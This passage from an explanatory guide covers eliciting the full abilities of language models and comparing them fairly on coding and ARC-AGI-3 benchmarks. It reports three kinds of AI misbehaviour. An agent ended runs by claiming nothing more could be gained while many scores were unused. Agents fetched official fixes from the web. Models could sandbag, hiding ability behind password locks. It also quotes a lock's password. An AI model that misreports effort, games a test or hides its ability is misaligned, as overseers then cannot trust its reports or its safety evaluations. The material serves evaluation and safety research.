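Repairing programs added the most, 13 points. Better prompts added five points, or only five puzzles, so chance may account for some of that gain. Greenblatt fitted a curve to the results for the best prompt and found that each doubling of the number of programs added about three points. He estimated that without repairs, the best prompt would have needed 100,000 programs per puzzle to reach 50%, and the first prompt 1.5 million. These figures extrapolate far beyond the data, but they suggest that a few days of work on prompts and repairs can replace a great deal of computing. The project took him six days and used more than 1,000 times as much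 computing per puzzle as earlier work on the benchmark. He has no figure for the same setup without written reasoning, so the contribution of the reasoning is unknown.

The filter used only the example pairs, which every solver sees, so the 50% is a fairer score than the 77.5% that Codex reached when HumanEval's own tests picked its programs. Part of the gain came from giving GPT-4o text versions of the grids, because it often misread the colours in images of larger ones. Greenblatt tuned his method on the training puzzles and on a separate set of test puzzles, which limits the selection bias described in the previous section. ARC Prize credits his method with 43%, using 2,048 programs per puzzle.

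### Larger budgets for agents

An agent works through a task in many steps, so giving it a larger token budget is the equivalent of drawing more samples. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, 10 to 1,000 times the usual limits. The five main benchmarks were Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-Bench Pro and three others covering mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge.

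In each attempt, a model could submit up to 999 answers. In one condition, the software confirmed only that it had saved the answer. In the other, it also reported whether the answer was correct. Repeated submissions improved results on every benchmark, and feedback on correctness helped most on SWE-Bench Pro and on Humanity's Last Exam, the test of expert knowledge. Ordinary programmers rarely get such feedback, but attackers often do, because they can see whether an exploit works on the target.

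AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. In AISI's own suite of short cybersecurity tasks, models solved about 8% of tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. AISI also tested models on a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

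The number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would need. AISI estimates thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and in a safety test those may be the ones that matter. More tokens don't always help, though. On HealthBench, the medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget, perhaps because the models had no way to check their answers. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a limit on turns or a timeout can also produce a plateau that has nothing to do with the model.

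Agents don't always use their full budget. In a 2026 case study, Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a prompt that would make a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, produce poems a hidden judge would score highly. The agent could learn the judge's preferences only by submitting trial poems for a limited number of scores. With larger budgets, it left a larger share of the scores unused.

The final result roughly doubled at every budget when the prompt included a general note and the agent's work was handed off to a fresh copy whenever it tried to submit. The note contained advice on how to search and the information that near-perfect results were possible. In each handoff, the fresh copy received a summary and all the earlier results. Handoffs also helped without the note. For GPT-5.5, just the sentences on what was possible raised the normalised score from 0.133 to 0.412 at a budget of 1,000 scores.

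Part of that gain comes from information in the note. It included the typical score for a good prompt, about 9 on the judge's scale, and described a 4 as far below that. An evaluator who doesn't know whether a task is solvable can't provide this information. The handoff is cleaner evidence of hidden ability because it contains no information about the judge.

Simply forcing the agent to continue worked badly. When the software refused a final submission until the agent had used 95% of its scores, the agent used them up on large batches of prompts it had already tested. When the software kept telling it to work harder, the agent ended 13 of 15 runs at the largest budget by claiming that nothing more could be gained, with more than half of its scores left on average. An agent's statement that it has tried everything is therefore poor evidence that it has. The task did not involve writing code,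 so the size of the gain may not carry over to programming.

### Models with an ability known to be there

When researchers search an ordinary model for hidden ability, they can't tell how much they missed, because nobody knows the model's true limit. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) solved this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding an ability on purpose. They trained models to work well when the prompt contained a password and badly when it didn't. The score with the password is the level a successful search should recover.

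For code, they took 3,837 problems from MBPP and APPS, a larger set of programming problems, keeping only those that GPT-4 could solve. They converted them all into C++ tasks that read standard input and print an answer, and built the lock in these steps:

1. They trained DeepSeek-7B-Coder, an open coding model, on solutions by GPT-4. This gave the strong behaviour.
2. They trained Pythia-1B, a far weaker model, to imitate those solutions, which it did poorly. This gave the weak behaviour.
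3. They trained the DeepSeek model to answer like its strong version when the password was present and like Pythia otherwise.
4. They tried to recover the strong behaviour without the password, and tested the result on the fifth of the problems that they had set aside.

The password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the task. Most of the weak training examples had some other sentence in its place, so that other added sentences would not unlock the model. One of these decoys was "Be careful when reading these questions." An evaluator who tried a dozen polite warnings like this would probably have seen similarly low scores each time and concluded that the prompt made no difference.

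Fine-tuning on a single good solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on code and maths, and 512 solutions did little better than four. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, a talk on the work, Krasheninnikov (2024) said that eight examples recovered most of the locked performance in maths. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, because each example teaches the model only a single letter.

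The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. The good solutions came from GPT-4. When Greenblatt and colleagues instead trained the locked model on solutions by Llama 7B, a weaker model, it became better than Llama but stayed well short of its own hidden level, however many examples it saw. An evaluator with only mediocre solutions to train on will therefore underestimate a strong model. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for dangerous abilities relied on examples from an earlier Claude, which weakens the tests' conclusions.

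An evaluator without good examples can still train the model on its own successes. In one method, expert iteration, the locked model wrote 640 programs in each of 50 rounds, 32,000 in total, and was trained each time on the 64 that did best on the tests. This recovered most of the model's coding ability. The method did much worse on maths when the model's locked answers imitated Pythia-1B, because almost none of those answers were right and there was little to reinforce. A locked model that wrote random text mostly failed to improve.

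The signal also has to measure correctness. When the reward was GPT-3.5's rating of how good a program looked, the model learned faster at first, but its programs later got worse because the highest-rated programs weren't always correct.

### Does a trained-in lock resemble an ordinary failure?

Greenblatt and colleagues list several differences between locks and ordinary failures. A lock can be a simple rule that checks for one sentence, while an ordinary failure may depend on the length, wording and format of the prompt together. The strong behaviour also came from recent training on the same kind of task, so it was probably easy to bring out. And because Pythia had learned to imitate good solutions, the locked model produced enough correct programs for reinforcement to work, which would not happen with a model that never attempts the right approach.

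In another experiment, the model solved maths problems well in English but badly in Spanish with plain-text formulas. The lock depended on this change of format instead of a password, which makes it more like an ordinary failure, and a few correct examples still unlocked the ability. In a further experiment, small models that had learned their lock from scratch needed two to four times as many examples as models locked by later fine-tuning. This suggests that a restriction that forms early in training is harder to remove, although the experiment used a toy task of chained functions and models with 18 million parameters.

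The locked models are also a poor test of prompting. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to make them resist clever prompts, so a prompt that broke the lock would show little about how well it would work on other models. The experiment is most useful as a minimum check. If a fine-tuning procedure can't recover an ability the evaluator deliberately hid, its failure to find an ability in another model is weak evidence that the ability is absent. A procedure that passes this check may still fail on other models.

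A model might also hide ability deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Roger and Greenblatt, writing separately about the experiments, explain that such a model could defeat reinforcement learning by never trying the behaviour it wants to hide. Training on good examples is harder to resist, but there may be no good examples of abilities that exceed those of human experts. They take the results as some evidence that models can't easily sandbag on tasks whose answers people can check. Coding tests are tasks of this kind. Roger and Greenblatt add that their training methods may work less well against a model that actively steers what it learns, and that a developer who wants to hide a model's abilities could probably rig the fine-tuning too.

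### How institutes organise the search

A search that tries hundreds of setups needs rules to distinguish real improvements from luck. AISI published its protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025. Before starting, a researcher chooses a baseline to measure gains against, decides how to analyse the results, and runs a small pilot. The checklist also covers data leakage and differences between the tasks used for tuning and those used for the final test. In the section on craft, AISI asks researchers to fix glaring failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that might help, including chain-of-thought. AISI treats the more intuitive parts as norms that will change with experience.

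Researchers at AISI report failed techniques as well as successful ones, in a shared format. This saves others from repeating the work and helps readers interpret a low score, which means little unless they know what the researchers tried.

The same ideas now have wider backing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives shared guidance from a group that includes the UK, the US, the EU, Japan and six other members. It recommends splitting the tasks into three separate sets:

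- two to five tasks for trying things out by hand
- 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning prompts and settings
- 20% to 30% for the final score, which the evaluators don't look at until tuning is over

The evaluators should also keep a record of every setting they tried and why they dropped it.

These percentages are only a starting point, and they work poorly for small benchmarks. An evaluator might split HumanEval's 164 tasks into four for exploration, 120 for tuning and 40 for the final score. At a true score of 73%, the 95% confidence interval on 40 tasks is about ±14 points, twice as wide as on all 164. A safety claim would need a much larger set, or several runs of each task on several benchmarks.

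### What safety frameworks require

The code of practice that supports the EU AI Act requires companies that sign it to search for hidden ability. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), they must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods, which must match both the abilities of likely attackers and the way people are expected to use the model. Examples include more computing at test time, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering. Signing is voluntary, and companies may show in other ways that they comply with the law, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The European Commission's power to enforce the underlying rules was due to start on 2 August 2026.

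The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, also compared what eight companies had disclosed about elicitation for their 2025 models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each described several methods. OpenAI, for example, allowed 12 attempts at each hacking challenge, but its GPT-5 report didn't specify which tests had used custom training or scaffolding. The institute marked Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud as "Not Mentioned". A company can do elicitation work without publishing it, but outsiders then have no reason to trust its low scores.

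Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework whose version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, asks developers across the industry to make a strong argument for safety at each level of capability. For sabotage by AI systems, it accepts that an early argument may rely heavily on what the models can't do. It also says that Anthropic can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Such arguments therefore depend a good deal on how well evaluators searched for hidden ability before accepting a low score.

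### When a low score means inability

METR (2024), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, bases its stopping rule on the causes of failure. Spurious failures, such as those caused by a bug that cuts off the instructions, have an easy fix that works on every task. The evaluator must fix them all, even if they first appear in the final test. Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept, have no obvious fix. Trade-offs are habits that help on some tasks and hurt on others, such as checking every step, which can use up the available tokens.

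The evaluator works on the tuning tasks until no spurious failures remain and they have addressed either all the major causes of failure or the five biggest, with new ones appearing in their place. The evaluator then declares that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. METR calls these guidelines reasoned guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation by them. The rule is good at catching carelessness, but an evaluator who stops after five causes may still get a score well below the model's limit. Measuring how fast the gains are shrinking partly addresses this problem.

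For a single task, the arithmetic is simple. If a setup has a chance p of solving the task, n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives

p ≈ 3 / n,

so 600 failures in a row show, with 95% confidence, that the chance is below about 0.5%. An evaluator would have needed roughly that many attempts to rule out an ability as faint as Codex's on the string-decoding task. The result holds only for the prompt and tools used in those attempts.

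For a whole benchmark, the evaluator plots the score against the budget and looks at the end of the curve. One doubling of the budget is too small a change to judge by. On the ARC puzzles, a doubling added about three points out of 100, which is easy to mistake for noise, yet Greenblatt's curve implied a gain of 20 points from a hundredfold increase and about ten from a tenfold increase. A test of 100 tasks has a good chance of detecting a ten-point gain. If a tenfold increase solves no new task out of 100, the same formula puts the share of similar tasks it could make solvable below about 3%. AISI is working on a related idea, the minimum informative budget, which it finds by checking whether more computing still lets a model solve harder tasks.

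For a coding benchmark, a reasonable rule is to treat a low score as inability only when all of these hold:

- The evaluator has read a sample of failures and found none that came from the interface, the answer format, a refusal or a token limit.
- The prompts included the plain task, solved examples and a request to reason, and the model ran at its highest effort setting.
- The model had tools and could run its own code, and fresh copies continued the work when it stopped early.
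- The last tenfold increase in samples or tokens added no more than two or three points.
- Fine-tuning on good solutions to similar tasks added little, and the same procedure could recover an ability from a password-locked model.
- The final score came from unused tasks, and a second team with a fixed amount of time failed to raise it much.

The exact numbers are judgement calls, and no experiment has yet shown how often a rule like this would be wrong. How strictly to apply it depends on how close the score is to a dangerous level and on what access the attacker has. If a model would be dangerous at 50% and the search levels off at 10%, a few missed points don't matter, but if it levels off at 45%, they could. An attacker who can only reach the model through a chat website can't fine-tune it, so the fine-tuning test matters less, unless someone might steal the weights.

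Many outside evaluators cannot fine-tune a closed model. They can still report that prompts, samples and tools within a stated budget did not bring out the ability, which is a weaker claim than saying the model lacks it.

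## Comparing models fairly and reporting the result

Searching for a model's hidden ability raises its score, so the gap between two models' scores depends partly on how hard the evaluator searched on each. Evaluators usually either give every model the same setup or give each model the best setup they have found for it.

The two rules can lead to different rankings. Suppose model A solves 70% of a benchmark with template 1 and 78% with template 2, while model B solves 74% and 75%. B leads by four points if both models use template 1, but A leads by three if each uses its best template.

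### The same setup for every model

Testing every model with the same setup takes few resources and is easy to repeat, and it keeps the evaluator from favouring one model by working harder on it. If two models get the same prompt, token limit and extraction rule, the gap between their scores can't be due to different instructions.

Giving every model the same prompt doesn't make a comparison neutral. For two checkpoints of a diffusion model, changing the code markers in the prompt reversed their ranking. A template that was common in the training data of one company's models also skews the comparison, even if nobody intended it.

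Using the same ten templates for every model reduces the problem. The evaluator can then report the average lead and how often each model led. In the example, A averages 74% over the two templates and B averages 74.5%, and each leads on one, so these results don't show which model is better.

### The best setup for each model

Skilled users adapt their prompts to the model, so the best-setup rule gives results closer to what they get. It also suits safety tests, because an attacker would adapt the prompt too. But the evaluator knows only the best setup tried so far, which depends on how many they tried.

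We can estimate the size of this effect with the winner's-curse arithmetic from Hu and Tang. Suppose A and B are equally good, the real differences between templates have a standard deviation of three points, and each score carries 1.9 points of noise. An evaluator who works for A's developer tries 16 templates on A and four on B. On average, A's best score will be 6.3 points above its typical template's score, and B's will be 3.7 points above.

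A therefore seems to lead by 2.6 points. About three quarters of a point is luck, which scoring on unused tasks would remove. The other 1.9 points would remain because they are real gains from the longer search, but it would still be wrong to conclude that A is the better model.

### An equal tuning budget

A compromise is to give each model the same amount of tuning. The evaluator sets the limits before seeing any scores, for example ten templates, two levels of reasoning effort, 100 tuning tasks and a day of reading failures per model. The evaluator then scores each model's best-performing setup on tasks not used for tuning.

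Repairs to the test software, such as a fix for cut-off replies, should stay outside the budget.

Any unit used to set an equal budget favours some models over others. Equal money buys more attempts from a cheap model, equal tokens favour a model that reasons briefly, and equal staff time favours the model that the staff already know. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite a comparison of five coding harnesses around one fixed model. One harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter (the code that connects it to the benchmark) and 73.4% with a full one. With only the minimal adapter, its ranking would have reflected how little work went into connecting it.

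An equal prompt-search budget is still better than an unstated one because it gives readers a number they can use to judge whether the comparison favoured a model. It also takes far less work than an open-ended search for every model.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the discarded reasoning

The clearest recent dispute over these rules concerns puzzle games rather than programming. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of turn-based games in which an agent has to explore and work out the goal for itself. At each step the agent receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions, but not the game's rules.

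The score compares the agent's number of actions on each level with a human baseline, the median among players who finished that level. A score of 100% means the agent finished every level of every game at least as efficiently as that baseline. The benchmark has a public set of 25 games and a semi-private set. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, uses the semi-private set for its official scores.

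In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-3, up from 0.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Sol had already beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed, so OpenAI's staff read through its attempts at the benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to two features of the official harness.

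The harness let Sol reason privately before each action and then discarded the reasoning. For the next action, Sol had its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, including Sol's early observations.

OpenAI ran the games again with two settings that ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex use. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation, and compaction replaces a long history with a summary. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI reports only the combined effect of the two settings, so their separate effects are unknown.

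The headline's "tripled" refers to the rise from 13.3% to 38.3%, a factor of 2.9. The better-known 7.8% comes from the semi-private set. Comparing it with 38.3% suggests a fivefold gain but mixes two sets of games, and there is no simple way to correct for the difference. According to ARC Prize's testing policy, the public games are harder and models should score higher on the semi-private ones, but Sol scored lower on them.

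A comparison between companies had the same problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Opus 5's figure is its official score, so the two models had played different games in different harnesses. OpenAI's experiment shows that the official harness lowered Sol's score, but it can't show which model is better.

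### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it both ways on the semi-private set. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses the context features that the model's developer designed, which for Astra meant keeping its hidden reasoning between requests and compacting long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score and a cost, here to the nearest $100, at every level of reasoning effort:

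| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

Changing the effort setting moved the score by 45 points in the Standard harness but by three points with the adapter, and every adapter run was cheaper than every Standard run. An evaluator who had studied reasoning effort in only one harness would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

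The top row also complicates OpenAI's explanation from July, because the adapter still added 61.5 points with effort set to none. If the model did no private reasoning at that setting, the adapter had none to keep, and the gain must have come from how it handled the rest of the history. Each entry in the table is a single run, so we can't settle this from the table, and it's also hard to know why Astra did worse at low effort than at none.

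Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own coverage did too, and gives the like-for-like figures as 62.7% and 7.8%. Readers could easily make the same mistake with ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in one column.

The next table adds three later models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives both scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but only the Standard score for Claude Fable 5.2. Fable's other score is from ARC Prize's list and almost certainly comes from the adapter.

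| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the Standard harness but trails it by two with the adapter. The four models' scores span 31 points in the Standard harness and 2.5 with adapters. With adapters, the benchmark therefore barely separates the strongest models. The Standard harness still separates them, but its scores also depend on how well a model works with only its own notes.

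ARC Prize now publishes both scores because the Standard harness compares models under one minimal interface, while the adapter measures how a model does with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize also argues that a future artificial general intelligence, or AGI, should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions, which is a reason to care about the Standard score. The adapter score is more useful to a customer who will use the developer's features.

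### General settings and harnesses built for the test

Evaluators who allow developers' own features have to decide which ones are acceptable. In a July reply to OpenAI, reported by The Decoder, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet ruled out harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general-purpose settings if their makers did not develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and every user of the API, the interface through which programs call a model, can turn them on.

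Harnesses on the wrong side of this line can score very high. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, a harness that has a model write each game's mechanism as a program, test the program against what happens and use it to plan. With Schema, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35%. Schema reran every game that scored below 80 at maximum effort and kept the higher result, which raises the score somewhat through luck, but by far less than the 82-point gain.

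Such a score depends on both the model and the harness, and the harness may not work on other tasks. The Decoder reports that in tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-crafted harness scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

The distinction also applies fairly well to coding tests. A request for one code block at the end of the reply is general, but a reminder to count positions from zero is not if the evaluator added it after reading failures on HumanEval's list task. A function signature reflects the benchmark's format, but it is part of the task and every model gets it. The distinction will be harder to apply if a developer notices a weakness on a benchmark and then adds a public setting that happens to fix it.

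Chollet accepts that using different settings for different developers creates "a potential parity issue", but he thinks this is tolerable as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported. The concern has some merit, because a large company can study its model's failures and lobby for a better setup, while the maker of a small open model may not be able to. Chollet says ARC Prize had a good deal of back and forth with OpenAI over how to test its models.

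But the shared setup may also have been unfair. According to The Decoder, the dispute was over whether ARC Prize had called Sol through an older kind of interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered. If so, using the same harness handicapped one company's model. A provider-neutral interface can use only the features all providers share, which most disadvantages models trained to rely on features outside that set.

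Parity also includes budget. ARC Prize's policy caps each semi-private run at $10,000, but every Astra run in the table cost more than that. If a limit like this applies to some models and not others, their budgets are no longer equal, so a report should state the limit that actually applied to each run.

### Swapping harnesses on coding tasks

Liu and Han tested whether the harness decides scores on programming as it does on ARC-AGI-3. They included a plain rerun as a control, which most comparisons lack. They ran seven models through three harnesses for coding agents: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. Claude Code and OpenCode are full products with file tools, long system prompts and automatic summaries of the history. mini-SWE-agent gives the model a command line and little else.

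The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes reported problems in real software projects. Liu and Han used all 45 tasks that human annotators had put in the two hardest groups, and they also tested four of the models on 447 easier tasks. They cut off the agents' internet access because, in early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the official fix from the web in 71% of their attempts.

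They then counted flips, meaning tasks that pass in one run and fail in the other. On the 45 hard tasks, these were the median results:

| What changed between the two runs | Tasks that flipped |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% |
| The harness | 13% |
| The model | 26% |

Swapping the harness changed the outcome of about six of the 45 tasks, about as many as rerunning the same harness did. The agents also edited nearly the same files after a swap as after a rerun. Each harness came first with two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied on the seventh.

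A harness that is really better at certain tasks should win them again in a second run. For the two Qwen models, Liu and Han looked at tasks on which a pair of harnesses disagreed in both of two runs. The same harness won both times on five of these tasks, and the winner changed on the other seven, as chance would produce. In the same comparison between the two models, the same model won both times on ten of 15 tasks.

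A single run can suggest a harness effect that repeated runs don't support. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set of tasks, the three harnesses finished within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, and the difference was statistically significant even after a correction for multiple comparisons. Over both runs together, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

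The study can't exclude small effects, especially on single models. With 445 scored tasks, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about five points on one model. With 45 tasks, it would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time. Results averaged over four models are much more precise. The average gap between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent was 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

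There were also clear exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by eight to nine points on the larger set. A possible reason is that Claude Code asks the model to continue when a reply hits the length limit, but OpenCode does not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended this way, and all but one failed. Raising the limit increased its passes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, which fits that explanation but is not statistically significant. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode instead led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points.

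Cost differed more than pass rates did. For GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, while for Claude Opus 5.5 the difference was under 10%. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. A harness with a shorter prompt isn't always cheaper, though. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three harnesses because it took 141 steps, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and each step sends the whole history again.

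### Why the puzzles and the repairs differ

A likely reason for the contrast is where the agent's progress is stored. In a software repair, most of it is in the project's files. An agent that forgets its reasoning can open the file it changed, read the error message again and rerun the tests. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the agent has to infer the rules from its moves. If the harness discards those inferences, the agent keeps only what it wrote in its notes.

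Liu and Han's data fit this account. Claude Code, which keeps the model's reasoning in the history, had no consistent lead. mini-SWE-agent does nothing when the history outgrows the model's context window, and with Qwen3.8-27B this ended 11 of 45 attempts on hard tasks. But most of those attempts were on tasks that the other two harnesses also failed.

The scoring differs too. ARC-AGI-3 lowers the agent's score for every action it takes beyond the human baseline, so a model that has to rediscover the rules loses points even if it finishes the level. SWE-bench Verified scores only whether the final code passes the tests, so wasted steps raise the cost of the run but don't lower the score.

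The harnesses also differed in how complete they were. Liu and Han compared three finished products that people use every day, while the ARC-AGI-3 comparison set a deliberately minimal interface against one built around the model. Coding scores also fell when a harness lacked something the model needed, as with OpenCode's unfinished replies or the minimal adapter that scored 19.1%. So the evaluator should first check the harness for anything missing or broken. After that, swapping one sound harness for another will probably change the cost more than the score.

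No experiment has tested this explanation directly. Researchers could do so by giving agents a long programming task, stopping them from saving notes to disk, and comparing a harness that keeps their reasoning with one that discards it. If the explanation is right, the gap should be much larger than the ones Liu and Han found.

### What published evaluations leave out

Readers can't apply any of these rules unless a paper describes how the model was tested, and most papers give little detail. Gringras and Salahshoor searched a database of academic work for papers from January 2022 to the start of April 2026 and kept 18,574 that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. They ranked the tested models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and compared each with the best model publicly available at the time of testing.

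The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind the best model, and the gap was growing by about four points a year. For comparison, 7.9 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.5, a later and larger model from the same company.

The size of that gap depends heavily on how the tests are dated. Only 18.4% of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor read in full state when the tests took place, so they had to estimate the date for most papers. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and used a ranked model, the median gap was 3.52 points. Researchers who report a date may also be more careful in other ways, but the smaller figure is the better measured of the two.

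They divide the problem into three parts. A paper may test an old model, test a cheap version when a stronger one was available, or not report settings such as reasoning, tools and temperature. They estimate that just over half of the abstracts then state conclusions about "AI" in general. A study that tested a small model with no reasoning or tools can therefore be taken as evidence that AI can't do the job.

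Several modest handicaps can compound into a large one. If nine independent choices each preserve 95% of a model's performance, the model keeps 63% overall (0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63). At 90% each, it keeps 39%. Gringras and Salahshoor offer this only as an illustration, since real choices interact and can compensate for one another. In the ARC-AGI-3 table, for example, reasoning effort mattered a great deal in one harness and hardly at all in the other.

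The audit doesn't show that the papers' findings are wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor reran none of the tests, and they write that findings from models behind the frontier can still be true. They propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for reporting which model an evaluation used and how it drew out the model's abilities. They want journals to enforce it and funders to require it.

For each model, ARC Prize publishes a configuration file with the model's name, reasoning levels and token limits, and it prices runs at public retail rates. The configuration must include any tool use, and ARC Prize's policy is to disclose and explain any reasoning level it leaves out. But it runs each configuration only once, so readers can't tell how much a score would change on a second run.

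A report also needs a date and a record of changes. TNW recounts that Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's announcement after the GPT-6 launch and found that five figures had changed. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back within a short time. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a hacking test doubled to 11.5%, a result from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points with the checkpoint, harness and run. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published figure.

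### A filled-in report

The report below compares two invented models on an invented benchmark of 400 Python functions. It applies both fairness rules, so readers can see how much the lead depends on the choice. Both models got the same ten templates for tuning. The template that did best on average across the two models reads:

```
Write the Python function described below.

{signature}
{description}

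Put the complete function, with any imports it needs, in one Python
code block at the end of your reply.
```

The software fills in the two fields in braces for each task. Model B did best with a variant that puts the answer-format sentence before the task, and the report includes the full variant in an appendix.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question answered | Which model more often writes a correct standalone function when a programmer asks once, without tools? |
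| Models and effort | Model A, version of 3 November 2026, and model B, version of 20 October 2026, both at high reasoning effort |
| Access | Each developer's own service, 1 to 3 December 2026, default temperature, no tools or internet |
| Tasks | 400 unpublished tasks with hidden tests, split at random into 100 for tuning and 300 for scoring |
| Extraction rule | Take the last Python code block. A reply without one counts as a failure. No other repairs |
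| Samples | One program per task, three full runs, scores averaged over the runs |
| Token limit | 32,000 per reply, reasoning included. Two of model B's replies reached it, and a rerun at 64,000 replaced them |
| Prompts tried | The same ten templates for each model, one run each on the tuning tasks. No other tuning |
| Spread on the tuning tasks | A: 74% to 84%. B: 66% to 81%. Ten equally good templates would differ by about 8 points through chance |
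| Score, same template | A 81.0%, B 76.0%. Lead for A of 5.0 points, 95% interval 0.5 to 9.5 |
| Score, best template for each | A 81.0%, B 78.7%. Lead for A of 2.3 points, 95% interval −2.2 to 6.8 |
| Rerun noise | Standard deviation of about 1.5 points per run for each model |
| Format failures | A: 0 of 900 replies without a code block. B: 11 of 900 with the shared template, 2 of 900 with its own |
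| Failures read by hand | 30 per model. None came from an unclear interface |
| Cost | A: $228 in all, about 15 cents per solved task. B: $84 in all, about 4 cents per solved task |
| Conclusion | A leads with the shared template. With a template chosen for each model, the lead is too small to separate from chance |
| Not tested | Repeated attempts, tools, higher effort and fine-tuning, so neither score is an upper limit on ability |
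| Changes since publication | None as of 5 December 2026 |
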